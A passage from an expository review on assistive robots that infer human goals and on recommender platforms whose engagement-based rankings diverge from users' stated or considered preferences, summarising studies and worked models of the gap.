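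Another objection is that a robot that increases one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows. In a shared kitchen, for instance, clearing one person's path may block another's. Robots that infer goals can do this too, for example by handing the only phone to one of two people who want it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* tries to address this by combining the power of everyone affected in a way that is meant to be fair. It also criticises earlier work on empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they achieve their goals.

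There is also little evidence from real people. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used only simulated people, and its robot had to learn by trial and error while observing every action the person took. This is hard to do in a real kitchen, though it is easy in a game.

### Letting people say where they want to go

A robot can also avoid inferring a goal by giving people an easy way to state it. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, in *Inference VS. Explicitness. Do We Really Need the Perfect Predictor?*, compared this with prediction. Eighteen volunteers each helped a wheeled robot carry an object past walls and columns, with at least eight possible routes to the finish. Everyone did this three times:

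- First, the robot responded only to its surroundings and to the force that the person was applying.
- In another run, a neural network also predicted the person's force over the next second, and the robot used this to infer the route they wanted.
- In the remaining run, the person could press buttons on the handle for left, right and straight ahead.

About half the volunteers had the predictor before the buttons, and the rest had them in the opposite order.

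In earlier tests, the network had predicted the force one second ahead with 92.3% accuracy. The route was less certain, because someone who pushes to the right may want to turn right or may only be avoiding an obstacle on the left. So an accurate prediction of the action still left some doubt about the intent, and the buttons removed that doubt.

Volunteers rated the two systems similarly for fluency, performance, trust and comfort, and rated both higher than the first run. People applied less force on average with the buttons than with the predictor (5.2 newtons against 8.0), a statistically significant difference. When asked to choose, they tended to call the buttons safer and easier and the predictor more fluid and natural, but they had no clear favourite for the task as a whole.

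In interviews, one volunteer wanted the robot to do the task without being told anything. Another said, "I prefer to have a way to take control when necessary". Users in Javdani and colleagues' earlier study were divided in much the same way.

Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu conclude that researchers should work on better communication rather than perfect predictors, but would keep a predictor for when people can't communicate. The study had only 18 volunteers, so there could be a real difference between the two systems despite their similar ratings. The volunteers always did the run without either system first, so some of the improvement over it may be due to practice. The study also suited buttons well, because the volunteers had only three directions to choose from and their hands were already on the handle. Someone with a motor impairment who is choosing among thirty objects may find it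 much harder to state a goal than to start moving towards it.

*Assistron* (2026) combines spoken instructions and joystick commands with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In its user study, people had to rearrange objects into a layout that the robot hadn't been given. They used the joystick 41.7% of the time and spoke for 14.8%, and the robot worked on its own for the remaining 43.5%.

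## Online platforms that predict clicks and aim at preferences

People scrolling through social media mostly don't tell the platform what they want to see, so the platform goes by what they do. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A platform can check such predictions almost at once against the behavior of enormous numbers of users, but it is much harder to find out whether people were glad to have seen what they clicked on.

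### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. call a task an *inversion problem* if its goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the behavioural data don't record directly. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure only how long a sound takes to come back. If an echo returns after 2 seconds and sound travels at 1,500 metres a second, the object is 1,500 metres away. But the speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, and if it were 1,450 metres a second, the object would be 1,450 metres away. Thousands more echoes would help the crew predict when the next one will arrive, but the crew would still need physics to turn that time into a distance.

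The smart pantry has the same problem with Doritos. A longer record of what its owner eats would help it predict whether they will eat the next bag, but it wouldn't show whether they wish the bag hadn't been there. Kleinberg et al. assume that the manufacturer just wants to make a pantry that people enjoy in the long run, so greed can't explain why the pantry learned what its owner would eat instead of what they wanted to eat.

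Kleinberg et al. find the same problem in programs that read X-rays. Developers usually train these programs on radiologists' diagnoses, so the programs learn to predict what a radiologist will say, even when the radiologist is tired. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. As far as they know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

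Kleinberg et al. therefore reject prediction as a substitute for inference, but they still connect the two. They propose an explicit mathematical model of how mental states produce behaviour, which roboticists call a human model. Such a model would also predict behaviour from preferences. This connection is more demanding than the one engagement-based platforms rely on, because designers have to get the human model right, and accurate forecasts don't show that they have. Kleinberg et al. also ask for more precision than psychology usually offers. For example, designers need to know how much more people stereotype when they act automatically, not just that they do.

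Even a very precise psychology would not settle whether to side with people's deliberate choices or their impulsive ones. Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Siding with the deliberate choice is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described. It seems right for the Doritos, but less so for someone who resolves to work every evening, keeps stopping to play with their children and is glad of it afterwards.

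### A user with two decision systems

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) had already analyzed a similar problem mathematically. In their model, a platform tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

Each user has two decision systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a visit:

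- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to System 2.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to System 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. The paper calls this *moreishness*.

While System 2 wants more, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item, for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items. After that, the content is worth nothing to System 2, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to System 1. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs the user $W$. The expected welfare $S$ and session length $T$ are therefore

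$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to visit in the first place, and the user stays away if $S$ would be negative.

Let $W$ be 1 and $q$ be 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses more moreish content, first if an item is always worth 2, and then if more moreish items are also somewhat better, so that $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$:

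| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Welfare if $\bar v = 2$ | Welfare if $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, engagement nearly doubles while welfare falls by four fifths. If the platform kept increasing $p$, visits would grow to 10 items at $p = 5/6$, where welfare reaches zero. Any further increase would make the user quit. The paper proves that the most engaging content always leaves such a user with no welfare. In the last column, some moreishness improves the user's welfare, but too much reduces it.

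The platform can't infer from session length which column it is in, or even whether its content is moreish or holds System 2's interest for longer. With $p = 0$ and $q = 8/9$, items worth 2 each also give an average visit of 9 items, but the user's welfare is 9 instead of 1.

Return visits are better evidence, because in this model System 2 decides whether to come back. But they are coarse evidence, since the user in the third column keeps returning until $p$ passes 5/6, whether a visit is worth 5 or almost nothing. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, proposes a survey that asks people about particular pieces of content and whether they intend to return to the platform.

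The model is a proof that a well-meaning platform can harm its users by maximising engagement. How often this happens depends on facts about people and content that can't be learned from a model.

### An audit of Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, looked for this kind of gap between behaviour and preference on Facebook. They compared the News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts from a user's friends, with the People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. People scroll past posts quickly but give more thought to adding a friend, as 300 people confirmed in a separate survey. If snap decisions are more prejudiced than considered ones, an algorithm that learns from scrolling should be more biased than one that learns from friend requests.

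Participants shared their screens over Zoom while staff recorded the first 60 posts in the feed and, for posts from people, the poster's apparent race. In India, they used religion instead, Hindu or Muslim, which names usually reveal. Participants rated each of these posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (they definitely wanted to see it). Agan and colleagues then compared posts that a participant had rated equally:

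| | News Feed | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the US | 662 | 436 |
| Advantage for the user's own group, US | 1.19 places | None detected |
| Advantage for the user's own group, India (200 participants) | 1.11 places | About 0.2 places, not significant |

The US data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places in friend suggestions. The estimate for India is less certain, and the true figure could be as high as 0.84. An advantage of one place in 60 was large enough that, in the US, own-group posts from the quarter that participants least wanted to see ranked higher, on average, than other groups' posts from the next quarter up.

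The ratings themselves showed little or no preference for participants' own groups. Participants didn't know that the study was about race, so they probably weren't hiding such a preference. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess the study's purpose, nobody mentioned race. The News Feed result also held for posts by people outside the user's family.

The comparison between the two algorithms is less secure. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms differ in other ways and that Facebook's exact methods are secret. They also asked different questions about each algorithm. For friend suggestions, participants rated how familiar the person was rather than how much they wanted to add them. The News Feed result is good evidence that a ranking can differ from what people say they want. The lack of bias in friend suggestions is weaker evidence that haste explains the difference.

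To test the effect of haste directly, the researchers had 981 people choose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a fast clock that showed milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a slow clock. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested their own group, while unrushed participants were 1.4 points more likely. Only the first figure was significant at the 5% level. If the two estimates are about equally precise, the difference between them could be due to chance.

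In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the advantage was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for unrushed ones. Neither advantage was significant, and the direction of the difference between them was the opposite of what the theory predicted.

The researchers also trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm moved own-group recommendations up by 2.7 places when trained on rushed choices and by about 1 place when trained on unrushed ones. In the second, it moved them up by 3.3 and 1.9 places, respectively, although the choices themselves had shown no clear bias.

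Ranking can enlarge a small bias in this way because an algorithm lacks data on some of the things that make people click. Suppose people click on 18% of posts from their own group and 17% of the rest, and the algorithm only has data on which group each post comes from. Sorting by predicted clicks then puts every own-group post above every other post, even though people would hardly notice the difference in their own behaviour.

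People then choose from that feed, which may add further bias. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of participants' ten favourites, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the ten that users had most recently reacted to or commented on. But the last figure comes from only 104 people, and people may comment more on close friends' posts for reasons unrelated to haste.

### Using a few answers to interpret many clicks

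Agan and colleagues suggest correcting the clicks with a small survey. For each type of post $x$, the platform estimates how far people's behaviour $c$ departs from their stated preference $u$, with both on the same scale, and adds the difference to the predicted behaviour:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{predicted } c + \mathbb{E}[u - c \mid x]$$

Suppose the predicted scores are 34 and 30 for two celebrity stories and 22 and 15 for two posts by old friends. The survey shows that clicks overstate people's interest in celebrity stories by 12 and understate their interest in old friends by 5. The corrected scores are 22 and 18 for the celebrity stories and 27 and 20 for the friends' posts, so a friend's post moves to the top. The platform needs only enough survey answers to estimate the correction for each type, because it can still use clicks to rank posts of the same type.

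However, the types have to separate people who need different corrections. Kleinberg et al. imagine a survey in which 50-year-old pantry owners strongly regret eating more than a few Doritos a week, while teenage athletes don't much mind. A single correction for everyone would serve neither group well.

Where surveys are scarce, a platform could compare several kinds of behaviour. Lingering on a post is probably more automatic than writing a comment, so if the two differ for some kind of content, the platform has reason to suspect that people are acting on impulse. No recorded behaviour is perfectly deliberate, so designers have to extrapolate. Suppose psychologists rate lingering at 0.8 and commenting at 0.4 on a scale where 0 is fully deliberate. Users linger on other groups' posts 15% less than on their own group's, and comment on them 9% less. If the gap grows linearly with the rating,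 fully deliberate users would engage 3% less. If it instead grows with the square of the rating, they would engage 7% less. Both models fit the data exactly, which is why Kleinberg et al. say that designers need a psychological model as well as data.

They add that a partial correction is still useful. Search engines already partly correct for people's tendency to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eye movements, and correcting for it improved search rankings.

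*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes Meta's large-scale use of the survey method. Meta interrupted randomly chosen viewing sessions to ask how well a video matched the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model predicts the answers from the behaviour forecasts that Facebook's main system already makes. When the new model classed a video as a true interest, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's old rules. Meta then gave videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demoted those with low predicted interest. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

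This is strong evidence that a few survey answers can help interpret many clicks, and that better inference need not reduce a platform's engagement. It is weaker evidence about considered preferences, because the pantry's owner could truthfully say that Doritos matched their interests even while wishing they ate fewer of them. Meta also judged the new ranking partly by the kind of survey it had trained the model to predict.

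### Ranking by what people say they want

Other platforms and researchers let people describe what they want in words. *CLEAR* (2026) presents a video recommender that lists a user's interests in plain language so that the user can correct them. Of the inferred interests that users rejected, 41% came from content they had watched without being personally interested, and another 29% were passing interests. In those cases the system drew the wrong conclusion about what people liked from a presumably accurate record of what they watched.

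Platforms can still get much better at inferring interests from viewing histories. In an offline test, about 81% of the first ten interests listed by *CLEAR*'s specialised model matched ones that users had confirmed, compared with 57% for the system it replaced. Once people have declared an interest, the platform also has to keep supplying videos that fit it. In a randomised test, a new way of doing this raised the paper's measure of engagement with declared interests by 8.3%.

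How a platform asks makes a difference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others filled in a structured form. Each then compared the resulting feed with a baseline:

| How participants stated their preferences | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
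| Structured form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants reliably preferred the new feed only after an interview. People may find it hard to describe their tastes on a form, or may not know what they want from a feed until someone asks a follow-up question. Even after an interview, more than a quarter of participants preferred the baseline.

*Compass* (2026) tested a feed that prompts people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll. Content they had asked to see more of made up 49% of what they saw and 59% of their watch time, compared with 20% and 21% for people who had to refine their preferences without the prompts. The prompts made no significant difference to how much people saw of the things they wanted to avoid. People who got the prompts rated their time as better spent, but that difference wasn't significant either.

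A platform can also make it easier for users to act on their preferences without changing how it ranks content. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large field experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted people to choose actively which news pages to follow. This lastingly reduced the partisan slant of the pages they followed, and the study's interventions brought those pages closer to users' stated preferences. People had apparently not chosen their earlier pages carefully, so a system that inferred their taste in news from those pages would have been partly wrong.

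### When stated preferences mislead

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of a user's true satisfaction. But answering a question is also behaviour, and it has its own biases. People may give the answer they think a researcher wants, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, or describe the person they would like to be. For example, someone might ask for documentaries during the day but want only comedies late at night. Designers therefore need a model of how people answer questions to infer preferences from the answers, just as they need a model of how people click to infer preferences from clicks.

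People's answers about what they want also leave things out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommenders, found that readers' explicit preferences captured their broad orientation better than they captured the range of what they read or how it varied with the situation. Someone who asks for politics and sport may still want to know about a flood in the next town. A feed that strictly followed the request would leave out the flood, but one based on past reading might include it.

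Some stated preferences are sincere and complete but still worrying. For each of 806 Twitter users, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they liked the algorithm's selections very slightly more than the recent tweets. But among political tweets, they liked the algorithm's selections less, and those selections were considerably angrier.

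The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. The share of political tweets hostile to the other side hardly changed.

Ranking by stated preference would have reduced the advantage of people's own race or religion on Facebook, but it could increase the advantage of their own politics on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, not just a habit of fast scrolling. If so, better inference of what people want would reproduce the bias. However, their simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and about half of those came from the engagement algorithm. A larger pool might have included civil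 posts from the other side that users would have welcomed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed had much less hostility towards the other side and no longer showed users more tweets from their own side.

Breaking ties this way adds a social goal to the user's own preferences, and the two can conflict. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings designed to serve social goals, for instance by promoting posts that appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to one of these or the normal ranking for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They also slightly reduced the positive experiences users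 reported.
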